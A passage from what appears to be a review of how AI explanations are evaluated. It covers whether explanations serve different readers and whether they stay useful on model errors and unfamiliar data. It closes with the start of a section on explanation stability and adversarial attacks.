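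Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting group sizes and margins of error, or by shuffling the group labels at random and checking how large a gap appears by chance. Pulling small groups toward the average, as MESD does, produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. The measurement is still worth making, but with 20 people in a group, an evaluator often cannot distinguish bad explanations from chance, so it is better to collect more cases before concluding that the group is well or badly served.

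## Whether explanations work for different readers

Equally faithful explanations can differ in how useful they are to readers. To measure inclusiveness for readers, an evaluator gives people an explanation, tests what they understood, and averages the results for each type of reader.

These averages need a baseline, because readers differ before they see any explanation. Suppose people who have worked in lending answer 70 per cent of questions about the model correctly without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, while other people answer 50 and 55 per cent correctly. The gap between the groups is 25 points with the explanation, but 20 of those points existed without it, and the explanation added 5.

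Popoola and Sheppard use "epistemic fairness" for the ideal that all groups should be equally able to understand an explanation, contest the decision and act on what they have learned. Identical attributions do not guarantee this. For instance, "your credit score is insufficient" and "50 more points would change this decision" can report the same fact but prompt different responses. People from marginalised groups may also be less likely to challenge a decision, even when they understand the explanation.

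Measuring whether explanations work for different readers requires human readers, or language models standing in for them. Popoola and Sheppard state that no current metric captures this property, which is true of scores that a program can compute from the explanations alone. But the last step of their own audit procedure does measure it, with a user study that records how many people in each group can identify the main reason for a decision and how many know how to contest it. The field has no agreed test of understanding, and the studies below measure quite different things.

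### A board game explained twice

In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) tested whether redesigning explanations for one neglected kind of reader helps everybody, much as kerb ramps for wheelchair users also help people with prams.

The redesign used GenderMag, an inspection method in which developers go through a product as a fictional user and ask at each step whether that user would know what to do. The method distinguishes five problem-solving styles: people's motives for using technology, how much information they gather before acting, their confidence with computers, their attitude to risk, and whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering. One fictional user, Abi, avoids risk, has less confidence with computers and wants full information before acting. Another, Tim, has the opposite styles. Abi's styles are more common among women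 and Tim's among men, but developers use only the styles in the inspection.

A development team had applied the method to a program in which two AI agents play a version of tic-tac-toe on a board of 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Each agent scores every square by its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and three charts display the scores of one agent, Blue. Playing the part of Abi, the team made 13 fixes, nine of them to the explanations. Participants later mentioned two of these fixes most often. One shows the exact chances of a win, loss or draw when the user points at a mark on a chart. The other is a permanent panel listing the five best-scoring squares for Blue's latest move.

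Hamid and colleagues recruited 69 people who had never taken an AI course, gave 34 of them the original version and 35 the revised one, and had them watch three games. Participants predicted Blue's next move 17 times and wrote down what they thought the agent was doing and where it went wrong. The researchers counted ten kinds of remark in the answers and weighted them with the help of the agent's creator. For example, each remark that Blue ignores its opponent's moves added 15 points, and each remark that Blue can learn subtracted 15. The total is the participant's mental-model score, which is meant to measure how well the person understands how the agent works.

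| Outcome | Original | Revised | Reported p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-model score, everyone | 109.12 | 129.06 | .0489 | .098 |
| Mental-model score, women | 99.06 | 127.50 | .0154 | .031 |
| Mental-model score, people with mostly Abi-like styles | 112.83 | 141.10 | .0299 | .060 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.1133 | 0.1264 | .0889 | .089 |

The first three reported p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and so halve the p-value when the result goes the expected way. Hamid and colleagues justify this on the grounds that earlier studies of GenderMag had all found improvements. A two-tailed test gives p = .098 for the main result, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −4 to +44. The researchers also randomly assigned 17 whole sessions of two to six people to a version,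 which may make the evidence weaker than assigning the 69 people individually would. The effect size (d = 0.40) means that a randomly chosen user of the revised version would outscore a randomly chosen user of the original about 61 per cent of the time. That improvement is worthwhile if it is real, but a repeat of the study could easily fail to find it.

The scoring also counts repeated remarks. Somebody who made every correct remark once would earn 52 points, so averages above 100 must come from people repeating themselves. A participant who writes more can therefore score higher without understanding more. Hamid and colleagues see very strong evidence for the two main fixes in the fact that the 27 people who mentioned at least one of them averaged 143.67 points, while the other eight averaged 79.75. But participants who write more would be more likely both to mention a fix and to score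 higher.

The study's other main result is that the fixes cut the gender gap by 45 per cent. The women's median score was 44 points below the men's with the original version and 24 points below with the revised version. The improvement among women is the best-supported result in the table. The 45 per cent figure is much less certain, because it compares the medians of four small groups and has no significance test.

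### Describing an AI or predicting it

People's predictions were, if anything, worse with the revised version. The error in the table is based on the difference between the agent's scores for the predicted square and the square it chose. The average error was about 12 per cent higher with the revised version, although the two groups did almost equally well on 11 of the 17 predictions. The revised version failed most clearly at the ninth move of the first game, which 8 of the 35 people using it predicted correctly, compared with 20 of the 34 using the original. The new panel still listed the best squares for Blue's previous move, but the opponent had since changed the position and the right answer was not on the list.

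There is no strong evidence that the fixes harmed prediction (p = .089) or improved understanding (two-sided p = .098). The p-value for harm is slightly lower, but the prediction test has 997 degrees of freedom, as if nearly every guess came from a different person, so it probably overstates the evidence of harm.

Hamid and colleagues argue that the outcome measured should depend on what the reader needs. Someone buying a self-driving car may need to predict whether it will brake for a pedestrian, but not which route it will take. Hamid and colleagues had asked their participants to understand and describe the agent, so they suggest prediction may not be a particularly relevant measure of these explanations.

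This advice is sensible for planning a study, but it is a less convincing reason to discount one of the study's own measures after an unwelcome result. Prediction also matters to many decision subjects, such as a refused applicant who wants to know whether 5,000 more income would change the model's answer. Predictions can also be checked against the model's behavior, whereas the mental-model score depends on its creator's opinion of which remarks deserve 15 points. Evaluators would do better to choose the main outcome in advance and report both measures, because someone who describes a model well but predicts its outputs badly may rely on it when they should not.

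### Whose understanding researchers have tested

Most of Hamid and colleagues' participants were students at one American university. Narrow samples are common in this field. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Ninety-nine of them did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. Nine tested only people from elsewhere, and 11 tested both.

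Of those 107 studies, 75 drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general, and 56 of the 75 had sampled a single country or region. Studies with broad conclusions did not have more diverse samples than the rest. One unqualified sentence such as "users prefer X" was enough to classify a paper's conclusions as broad, so the count of 75 probably overstates how many researchers believed their results held worldwide. Loose phrasing is less likely to explain why 193 of the 206 papers showed no awareness that culture might limit their results.

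Peters and Carman also hypothesize that explanations citing a model's inner states may suit some cultures better than others, a difference these samples may have missed. In psychological experiments, participants from countries such as the United States tended to explain people's behavior by their beliefs, attitudes or character. Participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms, the difficulty of the task or economic circumstances. Asked why a nurse is helping a patient, the first group might say that she wants to and the second that it is her job. One tutoring system told students that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest telling students instead that the exercise suited most users at their level. Of the 206 studies, 183 tested explanations that cite the model's internal workings, and none compared how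 people respond to the two kinds of explanation.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments studied how people explain other people, and readers may not want the same kind of reason from a machine. The category of inner-state explanations is very broad. Peters and Carman include feature attributions in it because these describe the model's decision parameters, yet an explanation that attributes a refusal to low income cites an economic circumstance. In the tutoring example, the alternative also adds information about other users, so students might prefer it for that reason alone. A fair test would present the same information in different framings and measure understanding as well as satisfaction in several countries.

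WUN (2026), a network of universities, plans an experiment to test whether explanations help people in different cultures trust an AI system to the right degree. Participants in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America would use a customised version of ChatGPT that shows how confident it is in an answer and why it gave that answer. The results could reveal regional differences, but they would not show whether inner-state explanations caused them.

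### Readers who cannot see the explanation

Researchers have tested explanations even less with disabled readers. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that evaluated explanations with users. Three mentioned accessibility, mainly color blindness, and only one of those included people who reported a visual impairment. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods, and both usually present their results as charts.

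Peixoto and colleagues built a website that predicts road traffic and works with screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud. It offers simplified and detailed versions of both LIME and SHAP, with a written description of each chart. Ten people with sight loss signed up for a trial session, but only four came, and one left because of technical problems. The other three, two blind and one with low vision, agreed that the simplified versions gave a better overall understanding, although participants favored detailed LIME explanations when they needed depth. Tables were hard to follow even when the screen reader announced the row headings, and one participant could not understand the detailed SHAP chart despite its description.

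Peixoto and colleagues acknowledge that three people cannot establish a general preference. The session also relied on discussion, including questions about what an imaginary blind traffic manager would prefer, and did not test whether anyone had understood the predictions correctly. A short explanation can feel clearer because it leaves out the difficult parts. The trial is more useful for finding faults, such as unreadable tables, than for ranking explanation methods.

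*The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) raises a problem with explaining the output of apps that describe surroundings to blind people. Many explanation methods for image models produce a heat map, which colors the parts of the picture that mattered most to the output. A blind user can see neither the picture nor the heat map. The app could read an explanation aloud, but even if it is well written, the user has no picture to compare it with. Choudhury searched four leading venues for research on accessibility and human-computer interaction, added papers from elsewhere, and found only ten relevant works.

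A sighted person can look at the picture and see that the app has mistaken a bottle of bleach for lemonade, or that the heat map highlights the shelf instead of the label. A blind user loses this chance to catch a wrong output or an implausible explanation. Neither can check whether the heat map is faithful to the model, because sight does not reveal that. To address the blind user's loss, Choudhury's main proposal is that descriptions should favor details the person can verify by touch, hearing or smell, taking the setting into account. For example, a blind person can check what the background of a photo contains at home, but often not outdoors. Deaf users of captioning software are at less of a disadvantage, because explanations of audio models already tend to be visual.

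### When an explanation costs some readers more

Readers also differ in how much of a burden it is to use an explanation, which tests of understanding don't measure. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, studied this with 283 online workers who stood in for content moderators. Each worker judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, six of them correctly. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw a saliency map, made with LIME, that highlighted the words that contributed to the classifier's output. The third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited tweet that the classifier no longer flagged.

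With counterfactual explanations, negative feelings rose by 4.11 points among Asian participants and 1.74 among the others (p = .045), on a scale that adds up ratings of six feelings such as sadness and fear. Yet the Asian participants were faster, taking 257 seconds over the 12 tweets, compared with 349 for the others (p = .012). Nguyen and colleagues point out that a platform that looked only at speed would have a reason to assign these posts to the people they distress most. *Explainability and Hate Speech*, a 2024 experiment with professional moderators, found that structured explanations made them faster, but a gain in speed doesn't show whether the explanations also caused distress.

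Across all participants, saliency maps were associated with a smaller rise in negative feelings than no explanation (1.70 against 3.42, p = .033). Nguyen and colleagues also report that people judged tweets more accurately with saliency maps than with counterfactuals, but average accuracy was 47.6 and 46.5 per cent respectively, so both groups were wrong more often than right. The stated effect size of 0.34 does not match these averages and their spread, which imply about 0.10.

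The differences between Asian and non-Asian participants are suggestive at best. Five measures in three conditions allow 15 comparisons, and about one would have a p-value below .05 by chance. Three did, but none would remain significant after the usual correction for 15 tests. The researchers also wrote the counterfactuals by hand, and some were still offensive. In one, they removed a hashtag but left the insult. The distress may therefore come from reading a second hateful tweet, and a better-edited counterfactual might not cause it.

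### One explanation for all or one for each reader

The obvious response to such large differences between readers is to fit the explanation to the reader. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and argue that research should move away from post-hoc explanations of complex models, partly towards systems tailored to particular communities of users. Tailoring explanations clearly helps when the barrier is known. For example, a blind reader needs speech or braille, however much a chart is improved.

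It is less clear which psychological differences matter. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports no significant differences in accuracy or mental effort between people who enjoy demanding thought and people who do not. This result gives designers little reason to build separate versions for the two groups, though it does not prove that the groups are alike. The task matters too, so a profile of the reader alone would not predict which version works. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) notes that contrastive explanations, which set one output against another, have improved decisions about people's emotions but failed to bring trust into line with people's perceptions in other settings.

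Profiles based on group membership can also turn into stereotypes. Peters and Carman warn that their own division between individualist and collectivist cultures carries this risk. Recent language models show how this can happen, though the evidence concerns advice rather than explanations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the advice of three AI systems with survey data on values in the users' countries. The advice was generally too individualist, but for Japanese users it was more group-oriented than the survey supported, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. When users wrote in their native language, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, so the same person could receive opposite adjustments from different systems. GPT-5.4 responded only to the stated country.

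The figures from the board-game study show how little a group label may add. About 24 of the 36 women and 12 of the 28 men had mostly Abi-like styles. If a company gave every woman an Abi version and every man a Tim version, about 24 people would get the wrong one (12 women and 12 men). If it gave everyone the Abi version, about 28 would. Sorting by gender would spare only about four of the 64 people a poor fit, and it would mean treating users differently because of a protected attribute.

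Letting readers choose how much detail they see avoids most of this. In the revised game, people who wanted exact percentages could point at the chart to get them, and others could ignore them. The panel of five moves, which misled people, was always on display and harder to ignore. But readers may not know which version would help them, and a cautious or hurried person may never open the detailed one, so the default still needs testing with different types of reader.

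Each version also needs its own faithfulness score, because a short version that mentioned only income would hide the postcode's role from applicants who chose it. A bank can safely vary the length, medium and wording, as long as every version includes the main reasons for the refusal.

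## Explanations in rare and dangerous conditions

The safety of explanations is their quality in cases where the model is likely to be wrong or where an error would do serious harm. It is separate from the safety of the model. A model that misses one cancer in a thousand is safer than one that misses ten, but the explanation of its single miss may still be useless. Safety also differs from adversarial robustness because the failures have ordinary causes, such as a new hospital with a different scanner or a street unlike any in the training data, rather than an attacker.

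### Scoring explanations of wrong outputs

The most direct measure is the average quality of explanations over the model's errors alone. If q(x) is the quality score, f(x) the model's output and y the right answer, then

$$Q_{\text{error}}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W}q(x),\qquad W=\{x: f(x)\neq y\}$$

Evaluators need a measure of explanation quality that still applies when the model's output is wrong. Faithfulness does, because an explanation can correctly identify the pixels that led a model to a wrong diagnosis. Agreement with experts is harder to use, because a pathologist has nothing to outline when the model reports a tumor that does not exist.

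Evaluators often leave out the model's errors. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared heat maps with pathologists' outlines of breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The best method reached an average overlap of 0.52, where 1 is perfect. This average includes only the image patches that the model classified correctly because, according to da Silva, the outlines are not a meaningful reference for incorrect predictions. That is a good reason to exclude false alarms, but every outlined patch contained cancer, so the excluded errors were all missed cancers. Since the pathologists had marked the cancer in those patches, da Silva could have checked whether the heat maps showed any trace of it.

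A method that explains detections produces nothing to score when the model misses a pedestrian, yet missed pedestrians are the ones a car is most likely to endanger. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) sampled 6,000 pedestrians from each of two sets of driving videos and explained one fixed model's detections. The study excluded 1,614 pedestrians from one set and 1,253 from the other because the model produced no matching detection for them.

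An evaluator can also measure whether explanations help to find errors. The evaluator repeatedly picks one correct and one wrong output at random and records how often the correct one has the better-looking explanation. A result of 0.5 means the explanations are no help, and 1 means they separate correct outputs from wrong ones perfectly.

### Ninety-nine routine cases and one dangerous one

Suppose a hospital tests two explanation methods on 100 chest X-rays. Ninety-nine are routine, and one shows a collapsed lung that the model missed. Method A scores 0.90 on every routine case and 0.10 on the collapsed lung. Method B scores 0.80 on all of them. A harm-weighted average gives each case a weight w for how much is at stake:

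$$Q_{\text{harm}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,q_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each routine case has a weight of 1.

| Weight of the collapsed lung | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 0.892 | 0.80 | A |
| 10 | 0.827 | 0.80 | A |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.80 | B |
| 1,000 | 0.172 | 0.80 | B |

The methods tie when a bad explanation of a collapsed lung counts about 14 times as much as a bad explanation of a routine case, so the choice between them depends on whether the hospital would weight the collapsed lung more heavily than that. The scores don't measure this, so the hospital has to estimate the harm and how much of it a better explanation would prevent. If nobody reads explanations when the model reports a clear scan, a better one prevents nothing, however serious the disease. The weight must also correct for any difference in how common collapsed lungs are in the test set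 and in practice. If they are one case in 100 in the test set but one in 1,000 in practice, the hospital should divide its weight by about ten.

Large weights make the result fragile. At a weight of 1,000, the average is about as noisy as the mean of 1.2 cases, so one mistaken score could reverse the overall result. Testing a larger number of dangerous cases is better than weighting a single one heavily. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) applies this approach to driving models. Evaluators name high-risk subsets of the data in advance and spend more of a limited testing budget on them. The same procedure would work for explanations. Publishing a separate score for each subset would also let a regulator who disagrees with the hospital's weights apply different ones. CVaR needs no such weights, but it does not account for harm.

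### Heat maps at a new hospital

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. One group of radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and a second group marked the same images for comparison. The best method was generally Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas that contributed to a network's output at one of its last layers. On average, its hottest point fell inside the standard outline 29 per cent less often than the point the second group chose, but for lung lesions the gap was 66 per cent. The heat maps were worst on small findings and complicated shapes. On two of the ten findings, however, they overlapped the standard outlines better than the second group's drawings did.

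This comparison, too, used only findings that the model had correctly identified. Saporta and colleagues point out that a heat map may be misplaced because the model relied on the wrong part of the image, or because the heat map misrepresents a model that relied on the right part. Readers cannot tell which from the overlap score.

In a separate analysis that included the model's errors, they found that overlap was better when the model was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285), and they suggest that heat maps may be safer to use with confident positive outputs. Part of this correlation may arise because the heat map has no outline to overlap when the model reports a finding that is not there, and such errors are presumably more common at low confidence.

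Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested directly whether heat maps can identify errors. They trained two neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each heat map by how far it concentrated on the chest:

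$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heat map inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If 90 per cent of the highlighting falls in a chest region that covers 60 per cent of the image, E is 1.5. They then measured how often a correct positive finding had a higher E than a wrong one, and did the same for the model's confidence, meaning how far its output exceeded the cut-off for reporting a finding. These are the results for the first network, which was convolutional.

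| Hospital | Positive findings that were wrong | Errors found by heat map (0.5 = chance) | Errors found by confidence (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heat maps were useless for finding errors at the two American hospitals, and in Hanoi they were less useful than confidence measures. Combining the two did not help. When Chapagai and colleagues added E to an error detector they had built at the NIH from confidence measures, it became worse in Hanoi (by 0.023 on the same scale). At the NIH, findings with more concentrated heat maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such findings were more likely to be right. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which diseases the network reported at each hospital.

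The second network, a vision transformer, gave no better results, and neither did LIME or SHAP. Heat maps were of some use for findings the networks had missed, but only after the researchers recalibrated the detector with labelled cases from the new hospital.

E is a crude score, since a heat map that highlights the wrong lung can still score high. The study is therefore strong evidence against an automatic alarm based on E, but weaker evidence against having a radiologist inspect the maps. Some of the supposed errors at the NIH may not have been errors, because a program extracted the labels there from written reports, while panels of radiologists provided the other hospitals' labels.

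### Unfamiliar roads

Florez-Zela's driving study shows how a faithfulness score can mislead in the cases that matter most for safety. The explanation method, D-RISE, covers random parts of an image 2,000 times and records which parts, when covered, weaken the detection of a pedestrian. Florez-Zela scored the explanation by deleting the highlighted pixels step by step and averaging the remaining detection strength. A low average should mean the explanation is faithful, because removing the pixels the detector relies on destroys the detection.

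In PIE, one of the two video sets, this average was 0.083 for the third of detections with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. Weak detections can get lower, and therefore better, averages just because they start with less confidence, so this difference doesn't by itself show that explanations are more faithful when the model is less sure. A detection that starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to zero averages 0.4, while one that starts at 0.2 and never changes averages 0.2. The second gets the better score even though deleting the highlighted pixels had no effect.

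Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections with similar starting strengths. In the middle of the range, explanations were still less faithful in PIE than in JAAD, the other set, by 0.034 to 0.048. A developer who had validated D-RISE only on JAAD would have overestimated its faithfulness on PIE. Because the detector had not been trained on either set, the study shows that faithfulness differs between driving conditions, but not that it declines as conditions become less familiar.

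*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a reason to expect that explanations that describe a model's internal activity using a learned dictionary of features will get worse on unfamiliar inputs. The dictionary covers the patterns of activity that familiar inputs produce, but unfamiliar inputs can produce others. The paper proves that the resulting mismatch grows at most in proportion to a measure of how far the activity has shifted, so a large shift need not cause a large mismatch.

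Recorded driving contains few rare hazards, so *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) edited fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. One planner had been rewarded during training when its written reasoning and its driving agreed. It responded appropriately to the hazard in 7 per cent more cases than a leading open model, a difference of at most about five scenes. All the models had low scores.

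### Spurious features that nobody suspects

A model that relies on a spurious feature can do well in testing and fail when that feature is missing or misleading. LIME exposed one such feature, the word "Posting", in the newsgroup classifier described earlier, but a stray word is easy to recognize. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a spurious feature that the user does not already suspect.

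In one experiment, networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty, so that a network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. To check whether it had, they added the tag to images that the network had placed in other age groups. They called the network spurious if it switched more than 85 per cent of these images to "pre-puberty". To count as normal, a network had to switch under 10 per cent, for this and every other artificial feature they tested.

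They then compared heat maps on a scale of visual similarity where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and more than 0.75 is high. The ideal map in the table highlights only the tag. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Desired value | Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Spurious network on tagged images; ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
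| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks, both on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against ideal map | Normal network on tagged images; ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when the network used it (0.56 against 0.65 for gradients). In a similar experiment with photographs of dogs, gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag. When the spurious feature was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even if the researchers knew what to look for.

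Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that heat maps of ordinary images do not reveal an unknown spurious feature. This fits Guided Backprop, whose maps barely differed between the two networks, but it fits gradients less well, since 0.37 is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The difference would still be hard to use, because an engineer with one suspect network has no normal version to compare it with, and two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for the same problem that works across all types of explanation. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective after all.

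### Signalling the limits of a model's knowledge

A system can also warn users that its output is unreliable. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this principle "knowledge limits". Under this principle, a system should identify cases that it was not designed for or cannot answer reliably, and should not give a judgment in them. In the report's example, a program that classifies birds should report that it found no bird when shown an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species when shown a blurred picture of a bird.

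An evaluator can measure how often the system warns when it is wrong and how often it warns when it is right. An evaluator can also keep only the outputs with the highest confidence and count the errors among them. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's positive findings reduced the share of errors from 57 to 42 per cent. Selecting by heat map reduced it only to 50 per cent.

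Chest X-rays from a new hospital are harder to detect as unfamiliar than a picture of an apple among pictures of birds, because they are still chest X-rays. A fixed cut-off can also become useless at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues set a cut-off using NIH data, and with it the convolutional network found 1 of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford. The network still scored patients with edema above those without it 83 per cent of the time, so a new cut-off could have caught many of the missed cases. A threshold for warning users can fail in the same way, so a hospital should use its own labelled cases to set both the diagnostic cut-off and the warning threshold.

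Heat maps can help show that conditions have changed. For the same kind of finding, the network's maps were often less concentrated on the chest at the new hospitals. But the network ranked patients better in Hanoi than at the NIH, so a change in the maps does not mean its outputs have become less reliable.

### Do explanations make systems safer?

The usual argument that explanations prevent errors has three premises: the failure shows in the explanation, the reader notices it, and the reader can act in time. If 60 per cent of failures showed in the explanation, readers noticed 60 per cent of those, and they could act in time on 60 per cent of the ones they noticed, explanations would prevent about 22 per cent of errors.

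The first premise fails when a faithful explanation of a wrong output looks exactly like an explanation of a right one. Suppose a model mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumor. A faithful heat map highlights the shadow, just as it would highlight a real tumor. Making the map more faithful does not help, because the model did rely on the shadow. For the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues studied, this follows from the arithmetic. If M(u,v) is the heat map's value at each of N positions before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, z is the network's score for the finding and b is a constant, then

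$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=N\,(z-b)$$

The map spreads the score over the image, so a confident false alarm produces strong highlighting, usually in the chest. Correct and wrong findings had similar median values of E, between 1.55 and 1.67. The map may still help a radiologist find the shadow, but the radiologist has to recognize the mistake from the X-ray itself.

Other failures may be visible in the explanation. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, a study of an eye disease in premature babies, heat maps for two missed cases were diffuse or centered away from the most prominent blood vessels, while those for two correct cases overlapped the main vessels. These four hand-picked examples show that a failure can be visible, but not how often.

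The second premise has little support from tests with readers. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about spurious features, the median rating of the spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt without leading people to reject the model. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, knew which spurious features to look for and had an explanation that tested for them by name. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found none that measured the effect of explanations on readers or their work.

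False alarms make a model's errors harder to notice. In the Stanford study, the hottest point of the heat map lay outside the area radiologists had outlined for 31 per cent of the convolutional network's correct findings. At that rate, if a model is right in 99 cases out of 100, a radiologist who questioned every misplaced map would question about 31 correct outputs per 100 cases to catch at most one error, and most people would soon stop checking.

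Depending on the method and the task, an explanation may arrive too late to act on. da Silva estimates that a microscope slide divides into 10,000 to 50,000 patches. Grad-CAM++, a fast heat-map method, takes 0.06 seconds per patch, or 10 to 50 minutes per slide, which is acceptable for overnight processing. SHAP takes 14.2 seconds per patch, or 39 to 197 hours per slide. da Silva therefore proposes using SHAP only when the model is uncertain or the fast map conflicts with the pathologist's first impression. Under this rule, SHAP would not be used when the model is confident but wrong and its heat map looks plausible.

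A driver has far less time, and D-RISE needs 2,000 altered images for each pedestrian, so Florez-Zela recommends using it for periodic audits instead of on the road. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado alert, which tells people to take action and gives only "Tornado Warning" as the reason. An emergency warning in a car would have to be about as short, and engineers would study the detailed explanation afterwards.

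Engineers investigating a crash need to know its cause. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) argue that safety standards for automated driving require a chain from cause to effect, which SHAP's ranked list of features cannot provide. They altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness, and examined failures in which the planned path shifted but the system's stated reason did not. SHAP ranked the alteration among its top five features in 52.9 per cent of the cases they checked.

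Priyadershi and colleagues favor causal models, which represent which variables affect which others. The causal model they fitted connected only three of the seven alterations to changes in the car's path, although a direct comparison with unaltered clips showed effects for all seven. A separate program, trained to identify the alteration from the system's behavior, was right about 30 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing the most common alteration.

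## Explanations that change under small changes to the input

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers and classifies attacks that make explanations misleading, mainly by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. An attacker can change the data by altering the one input to be explained or by poisoning the training data. An attacker can change the model by retraining it until its explanations mislead. A backdoor attack changes both, so that the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph. Altering a single input is the simplest of these attacks because the attacker doesn't need to take part in building the model.

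A small change to an applicant's file can affect the bank's prediction, its explanation or both.

| Prediction | Explanation | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The bank still refuses the applicant but blames debt instead of postcode |
| Different | Same | The bank approves the applicant, with the attribution that went with the refusal |
| Different | Different | The bank approves the applicant, with a new attribution that makes the approval look normal |

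Baniecki and Biecek call an attack that changes only the prediction "full disguise", and one that changes both the prediction and the explanation a "red herring". The examples they cite used backdoors, but the distinction matters for any altered input, because stability scores are designed for the case where only the explanation changes. Under full disguise, the explanation is perfectly stable, as the attacker intends. When both change, the new explanation may be correct, since a different prediction usually has different reasons.

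### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure the largest change in the explanation φ per unit of change in the input, among all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of the original. This is the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

A category such as the type of a criminal charge can't change by a tiny amount, so for such data they compare only real cases from the test set.

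Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation anywhere within a radius r:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes, so that methods with different scales become comparable, and consider only altered inputs that keep the same predicted class:

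$$\text{relative stability}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\bigl(D(x,x'),\,\varepsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

D can be the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the model's internal representation of it, or the change in the model's raw output scores. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. A lower value means a more stable explanation for all these measures, despite the name of the last one.

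Other scores compare rankings. Suppose a trivial change to the refused applicant's file leaves the estimated probability of default at 0.60 but changes the attribution as follows.

| Feature | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Debt | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Years in the job | −0.07 | −0.03 |

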